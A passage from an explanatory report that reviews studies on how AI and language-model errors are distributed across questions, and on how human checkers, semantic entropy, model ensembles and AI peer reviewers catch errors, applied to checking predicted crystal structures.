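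In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that language models' errors are scattered across topics. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to knowing little calculus. Schneier and Sanders write that a language model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and that it will be equally confident in both cases. Many ordinary safeguards rely on knowing what mistakes people tend to make. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task too long, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation.

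If this were true of crystal predictions, a chemist could not single out a suspect category of predictions to check. But the essay is an opinion piece with no measurements, and it describes several errors that recur in recognisable circumstances. For example, language models tend to guess familiar place names when asked about unfamiliar places, and to overlook facts in the middle of long documents. A checker could look for either of these errors, even if the mistakes occurred in every topic.

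Earlier experiments had found that errors were common but unevenly distributed. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest of them from 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transformations of text or data. For each task, they used a measure of difficulty that matched people's expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram.

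Difficulty predicted errors well for nearly every model and task, so a checker who began with the hard questions would have found more errors. But models also made errors on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right. Someone who saw a model add two 50-digit numbers correctly could reasonably but wrongly expect it to add 3,913 and 92 correctly.

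Newer models also declined to answer less often and instead gave plausible wrong answers. Early models had frequently avoided a question or produced something that was not an answer, which made the failure obvious. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge the models' answers, the participants often accepted wrong ones, including on questions they recognised as hard. The models' errors and the participants' oversights were both rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, tasks that are easy to check. Most of the participants were not experts, so the result is weak evidence of how a crystallographer would do with a diffraction pattern.

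The direct follow-up, an addendum by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, is much weaker evidence. It collects dozens of examples of the same problems in o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Selected examples can show that the problems persisted, but not how common they were. Newer models have since replaced all four, and no one seems to have repeated the full study on the models of 2026.

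Hägele and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models' accuracy still fell on questions that needed longer reasoning, and that larger models improved fastest on the hardest questions, much as GPT-4 had. Different models also tended to reason for longer on the same questions, but on GPQA, people's difficulty ratings did not clearly predict which questions these were. Models' difficulties may therefore follow a pattern that people can't easily predict, although another model's reasoning length would give some indication of it.

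### A search for questions that fail together

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested more directly whether mistakes cluster. If several questions depend on the same piece of knowledge, models that lack it should get them all wrong and models that have it should get them right. Ali gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models, many of them small, and looked for groups of questions that the same models got right or wrong together.

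Strong models do well on most questions and weak ones do badly, which makes almost any two questions look related. Ali therefore simulated models that differed only in overall skill and looked for more grouping among the questions than the simulations produced. The largest such group reflected the letter of the correct answer (A, B, C or D), not the topic. One model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" in 81% of its replies, so it appeared to be good at questions whose correct answer was A.

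Ali checked this by moving the answer options to different letters and asking the questions again. The grouping followed the letters, whereas it would have stayed with the questions if a lack of knowledge had caused it. Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four arrangements. The remaining grouping was barely distinguishable from chance, and it disappeared when Ali removed a few models, including near-duplicates such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

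The finding of little clustering by subject beyond general skill gives Schneier and Sanders some support, but it is limited. In simulations, the rotated test nearly always detected a second skill as important as the first, but detected one half as important only about a fifth of the time. The method also leaves out questions that all the models got right or all got wrong, so it could not find a gap in knowledge that made every model fail every question that depended on it. Similarly, it could find a fault that only some materials generators have, but not one that they all share.

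Llama-3.2-1B's preference for "A" is a patterned error. A checker who sorted the model's mistakes by subject would have found them in many subjects and might have called them random. Sorting them by the position of the correct answer would have revealed the pattern. Errors can therefore look random when nobody has grouped them the right way. The doubtful orderings in GNoME's list might also have looked random to someone who sorted the compounds by crystal structure instead of by pairs of similar metals.

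### Why the findings need not conflict

| What the researchers compared | Works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model's repeated answers to the same question | Hägele and colleagues | Less consistent with longer reasoning; the effect of model size depends on difficulty |
| Different models' answers to the same question | Kim and colleagues; Goel and colleagues | More accurate models make more similar mistakes |
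| Answers to different questions | Zhou and colleagues; Ali; Schneier and Sanders (opinion only) | Difficulty predicts errors but easy questions are not safe; little sign of clustering by topic |

Errors can be inconsistent and shared at the same time. Suppose every question in a test has one tempting wrong option, and two models each independently choose it 40% of the time and otherwise answer correctly. By the formula above, each model has an incoherence of 0.6, so most of its error is scatter. But whenever both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. Hägele and colleagues could therefore find more scatter in such models, while Kim and colleagues could find perfect agreement.

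Neither incoherence nor the rate of agreement depends on what the questions are about. Suppose two models make the same 50 mistakes in 1,000 questions every time they are asked. Their incoherence is 0 and they always agree, whether all 50 mistakes concern compounds with two rare earths or each concerns a different kind of compound. This is because both calculations treat each question separately and then add up the results. But a chemist who checks the rare-earth compounds first would reach all 50 mistakes early only in the first case.

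Therefore, only the spread of errors across questions is directly relevant to pattern-based checks. Rising incoherence does not directly support the claim that better systems will be left with idiosyncratic errors, and rising agreement between models does not refute it. Among the studies that compare different questions, Zhou and colleagues found that errors were strongly related to difficulty, while Ali found little pattern beyond overall skill and answer letters. Neither study followed the spread of errors through to current models, so they can't show whether errors are becoming more scattered.

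### How far this applies to crystals

None of these studies tested crystal prediction, where some of their measures would mean little. A trained potential normally gives the same energy every time it receives the same structure, so its variance and incoherence, as Hägele and colleagues define them, are zero however scattered its errors are across compounds. A generator that draws structures at random does vary between runs, but users usually want that because they are asking for many different candidates.

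The agreement rate that Kim and colleagues used has a similar limit. If the question is whether two metals will order or mix, only one answer can be wrong, so any two models that are both wrong must agree. CAPA would still be informative, because it also counts how often the models are wrong on the same compounds. A full crystal structure can be wrong in so many ways that two unrelated systems would almost never propose the same wrong structure by chance. Even modest agreement would therefore suggest a common cause, such as the same training data.

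Hägele and colleagues note that bias can arise when a model fails to reach its training target or when that target differs from what people want. They think the second source was unimportant in their tasks, but they worry that it would dominate elsewhere as more capable models eliminate the other errors. They did not test this. GNoME's unlikely orderings are the closest parallel to the second source, because its target was low DFT energy rather than what would form in a furnace. If they are right, improvement would leave more uniform errors, as halving only the random error did in the invented screening example.

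Shared training data is probably another parallel between the potentials and language models. It led the three early potentials that Deng and colleagues tested to all underestimate forces. Language models may also share errors because they learn from similar text, although neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues established this as the cause.

The results on long reasoning probably apply best to language models that plan experiments or interpret measurements over many steps. Such a system might identify different phases in the same diffraction pattern on different runs. GPQA and SWE-bench have a definite standard of success, but two competent groups still disagree about some of the A-Lab's samples. To measure bias there, a researcher would first have to settle which identification was right.

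Researchers could test the spread of errors on crystals with fairly little effort. They could have an older and a newer language model classify a sample of the formulas that Jakob and colleagues used for their disorder classifier, and check whether each model's errors concentrate in particular element pairs, structure types or numbers of elements. Recently published crystals would make a better test than old ones, because the models' training data may include some of the answers. The researchers would also need to choose the groupings before looking at the errors, or check any pattern on a new sample.

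## How well people and software catch errors of no familiar type

If the errors left in a list of predicted crystals had nothing in common, a chemist could no longer start by checking the rare-earth pairs. The chemist would have to notice each error separately, usually after reading many correct entries. Psychologists have studied simpler versions of this task for two decades, and computer scientists have built several checks that do not rely on a known error pattern.

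### Searching for something that is rarely there

In most experiments on visual search, at least half of the pictures contain the target, but most luggage scans and mammograms contain nothing dangerous. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, therefore had people look for tools in artificial luggage scans. When the share of scans with a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the share of tools that people missed rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

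Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and later experiments have confirmed it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when 10% or fewer of the pictures contain one. Training doesn't prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and US airport security officers, and others in which drivers overlooked road hazards that had become rare.

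People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they stop looking too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that when targets are rare, people inspect less of each picture before moving on, and that they never look at most of the targets they miss. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, adds that people seem to want stronger evidence before they report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms. Some misses are hasty responses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of their misses if they could correct their previous answer.

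For scattered errors, the rarity of each type may matter as well as the rarity of errors overall. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), analysed a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Errors in a list of crystals could be as rare as the items in the second group, even if 10% of the entries were wrong. If those errors fell into 100 equally common types, each type would affect only 0.1% of the entries.

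The players also knew what they were looking for. In *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms*, people missed targets more often when they knew only the category than when they knew the specific object. Someone who reads a list for "anything chemically odd" also knows only the category.

Attempts to reduce the effect have had limited success. Wolfe and other researchers tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of pictures with many targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but this also increased false alarms. The study of probe trials added known targets and feedback to a search for a letter T among Ls, and people missed fewer rare targets. But when people searched for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended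 on how often it appeared in the probes. An editor who slipped known bad crystals into a chemist's pile might therefore keep the chemist alert to those faults but not to others.

The same effect would make a random audit of a good list less reliable than the formulas for perfect checks suggest. Suppose a chemist misses 10% of errors when half of the entries are wrong, and 40% when only 1% are wrong. Thirty random checks of the better list would find at least one error 17% of the time, compared with 24% if the chemist had stayed as alert. This loss of reliability would also occur with patterned errors.

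How much of this applies to chemists depends on how they work. Cheetham and Seshadri read 250 GNoME entries for obvious faults, which is something like a visual search. Leeman and colleagues instead fitted rival models to a diffraction pattern whether or not anything looked wrong. A fixed procedure like this leaves less room for stopping early, although a chemist can still choose too few rival models. Nobody seems to have measured the prevalence effect in chemists who review predicted crystals.

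### Twenty experts and one network

One well-known test of chemists' judgement about which compounds can exist compared 20 materials experts with SynthNN, a neural network that Antoniuk, Cheon and colleagues trained on the compositions of inorganic compounds that chemists have made. The experts and the network had the same task of picking out compounds that chemists could make. According to *Predicting the synthesizability of crystalline inorganic materials* (2023), SynthNN did better than every expert. Its precision, the share of its choices that were right, was 1.5 times that of the best expert, and it finished about 100,000 times faster.

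Antoniuk and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the network's precision was 3.6 times the average expert's. If both ratios describe the same version of the test, the average expert's precision was about 40% of the best expert's, so the choice of checker matters a great deal. Antoniuk and colleagues point out that a chemist typically specialises in a few hundred materials, whereas the network had learned from the whole record.

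The test is only an indirect measure of how well experts find mistakes. It tested judgments about compositions, while the main complaint about GNoME was that plausible compositions had implausible structures. A composition missing from the record of known compounds may still be possible to make, so some of the choices counted as wrong may have been right. And because SynthNN was trained on familiar chemistry, its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of error.

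*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reported a later test that was less favourable to SynthNN. The network identified 82% of the compounds that chemists had made, but only 43% of its positive predictions were correct. A rule that accepted everything within 50 meV per atom of the hull identified 80%, and 53% of its positive predictions were correct. The original study found SynthNN seven times as precise as a method based on DFT formation energies. The two tests used different compounds, and precision depends strongly on the share of compounds in a test that can be made. SynthNN's lead over the experts might also change with the test.

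*Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of 20 synthesis recipes from language models with those of eight volunteer experts, using seven criteria. GPT-4o and the experts showed no significant agreement on whether the recipe was feasible or the equipment suitable, even when the researchers counted only the three most confident experts. However, 20 recipes are too few to show a weak relationship. The study also measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it gives no estimate of how often either the experts or the model would catch a bad recipe.

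### Asking the same question again

Software can look for doubtful answers without data on earlier mistakes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this by asking a language model the same question several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varies.

Suppose that someone asks a model ten times which structure a certain oxide has. The ten answers all use different words, but five of them mean spinel, three mean olivine and two mean perovskite. A program first sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, it then takes the share p of the answers in each group and calculates the entropy

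−Σ p ln p = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03.

If all ten answers had meant spinel, the entropy would have been zero. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded sentences would count as ten different answers, with an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, even if they all meant the same thing. A user can set a threshold and check every answer whose entropy is above it.

The calculation uses only one question, so it works equally well whether or not the model makes similar mistakes on other questions. It can therefore detect idiosyncratic errors, but only those that vary from run to run. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that it detects these arbitrary wrong answers, which they call confabulations.

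Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They took a model's most likely answer, sampled 15 more, and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. They then calculated how often semantic entropy was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one; guessing would score 0.5. For four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions, the scores were 0.82–0.92 for errors that varied and 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent errors.

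This failure follows almost directly from the definition, because 16 matching answers have no entropy. The scores can be below 0.5 because some right answers vary. The drop in other methods' scores is more informative. Tan and colleagues trained small networks to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. Even when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, scores fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86 for self-consistent errors. Adding the internal activity of a second language model raised those scores to 0.81–0.93.

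In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers to the same question, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy would therefore detect a smaller share of the errors as the models improved. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were less consistent.

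A second model can help because it may not repeat the first model's errors. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Earlier work found much higher rates of agreement between models, but it counted only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model answered correctly, and the much larger Llama model could probably answer many of them.

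Comparing repeated answers can also raise false alarms. *SAC3* (2023) describes a question about a US senator that ChatGPT answered correctly with randomness turned off, but wrongly in several different ways with it turned up. Comparing those answers would have cast doubt on the correct one. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

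### Asking several models

A trained potential gives the same energy for the same crystal every time, so repeating the calculation doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2022) explains that the usual method is to train several networks on the same data from different starting points and treat the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. GNoME used ten networks for this purpose.

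The spread can be small even when every prediction is wrong. Suppose that a compound is really 20 meV per atom above the hull and that five networks predict −12, −9, −10, −8 and −11. Their average is −10 and their spread is only about 1.5, so the compound looks stable. Each prediction is about 30 meV per atom too low, but comparing the predictions reveals only the small differences between them.

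*On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues, 2023) compared the spread of the networks' predictions with the actual errors for liquid silicon, crystals with and without defects, and surfaces. The networks were generally overconfident, and their spread was a poor guide to the size of the errors. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) cites a similar result for defects in tungsten, where the spread reflected random differences between networks but not the errors caused by the form of the model.

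Using more varied models should help. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, combined existing universal potentials instead of training copies of one. They used disagreement among the potentials to choose which structures needed further calculation, and reached nearly full accuracy for tungsten with 4% of the DFT results otherwise needed. But models with different designs can still make the same errors, as the early potentials did when they underestimated forces.

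Even potentials that perfectly reproduced DFT would share its errors. *Errors that matter* (2026) notes that ordinary uncertainty estimates leave out the approximations in the quantum-mechanical calculation, which are often the main reason that predictions differ from experiments. It trains potentials on several kinds of electronic-structure calculation and adjusts the ensemble to match measured energies, lattice sizes and stiffness. The ensemble's spread then includes errors that a single reference calculation would hide, though it would still not reveal disorder that nobody had modelled.

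Disagreement is more informative when the two sources have little in common. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how the chemist Sebastian Pios found that his AI model's predictions of boiling points disagreed with a reference database more than 75 years old. He first assumed that the model was wrong, but the original papers showed that the errors were in the database. He noticed the problem without knowing what kind of mistake to expect, but he needed the papers to determine which source was wrong.

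### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Language models that review whole papers provide a broader test, because they aren't told which mistakes a paper contains. Several studies planted errors in finished papers and measured how many these systems caught. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used ten psychology papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight subjects, ranging from econometrics to genomics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used 15 papers each from astrophysics and machine learning. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used five machine-learning papers that members of the research team had co-written.

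| Test | Planted errors | Caught by the best system tested | Caught by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak, psychology | 100 | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight subjects | four types | 71.6% | 83.3% (six models) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 70.6% | – |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 81.1% | – |
| Bianchi and colleagues, machine learning | 90 | 60% (one system) | – |

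These rates are high for reviewers who were not told what was wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested how much it helps to know what to look for, by giving each model either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 caught about 61% of the errors either way, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12% with the short request and 37% with the long instructions. In machine learning, the long instructions raised GPT-5.5 from 64% to 81% and Gemini from 11% to 51%. The best model thus caught most errors without the long instructions, but weaker models relied heavily on them.

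However, the planted errors were still somewhat familiar. Zubeldia and colleagues' errors concerned citations, mathematics, numbers or internal consistency, and their long instructions covered the same four areas. Litvak drew his from a list of 62 types of error in psychology. A test of this kind can't include an error that its designers haven't thought of.

Litvak's results do show that reviewers tend to overlook one type of error, the omission. Every system missed the same seven of his 100 errors, and in all seven he had deleted something the paper needed. In one paper he removed the statements about preregistration and about having reported every measure, and no system flagged their absence. Running the same models three times caught no further errors. This gap is worrying for materials predictions because the central flaw in the GNoME paper, the missing comparison with disordered crystals,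 was also an omission.

Mistakes that nobody planted are a better test of how well a checker catches unfamiliar errors. Bianchi and colleagues ran their GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 published machine-learning papers, then examined 316 of its error reports from 60 of those papers. They confirmed 263, or 83%, as real mistakes. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the correct figure must have come from its training data. A checker trained on the relevant facts can find a mistake like this even if it resembles no other mistake in the paper.

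Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human reviewers more directly in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms made a point that no human reviewer of the same paper had made, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. These extra criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than those that humans also raised. In several cases the AI reviewer had opened the paper's source code, which one scientist admitted rarely having time to do.

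The AI reviewers also had recurring weaknesses. The most common, noted in 54 of 260 comments about weaknesses, was not knowing what a field accepts as normal. Another 37 comments were about the AI reviewers claiming that something was missing when it was in the paper. The three AI reviewers, which used models from different companies, together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms. When each criticism from one AI reviewer was paired with each from another, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two humans. Some of this difference arose because the AI reviews were shorter, but a second AI reviewer probably adds fewer new criticisms than a second person.

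### False alarms

How often the AI reviewers were wrong depends on who judged them and what counted as a mistake. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, scientists considered 82–86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. Zubeldia and colleagues ran AI reviewers on papers without planted errors and counted only flags that were clearly false. Apart from two small specialised models, the reviewers had false-alarm rates below 9% on astrophysics papers and up to 23% on machine learning papers. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers. Language models made many of these judgements, so the rates may be skewed by mistakes the judges shared with the reviewers.

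Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Users in Nguyen and colleagues' public trial liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, and complained mainly about false alarms and trivial points.

These figures are shares of the flags, and they would be much worse on a list with fewer errors. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, so it had many real ones to find. A predicted crystal also has no written argument for a reviewer to check. An AI reviewer might have noticed that the structure the A-Lab fitted for Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ differed from the predicted one, but it would have had little chance of spotting the wrong stacking in Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, because the same error appeared in the earlier literature.

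### Which checks work on which errors

An error can belong in more than one column of the table. Only the first check needs the errors to have a known pattern.

| Check | Patterned errors | Repeatable errors | Errors shared with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a known pattern | Finds them once someone has described the pattern | Finds them if they fit the pattern | Finds them if the rule comes from independent evidence |
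| Random audit | Finds them as often as equally common scattered errors | Finds them | Finds them if the verification is independent of the models |
| Repeated answers (semantic entropy) | Flags those that vary between runs | Misses them | Flags those that vary between runs |
| Disagreement among models | Flags those that the other models don't make | Flags those that the other models don't make | Misses them |
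| AI review | Finds many contradictions and wrong calculations, but often overlooks omissions | Finds them if the reviewer recognises the mistake | May miss them if the reviewer has the same blind spot |
| Comparison with a new measurement | Finds them if the measurement can distinguish the alternatives | Same | Same |
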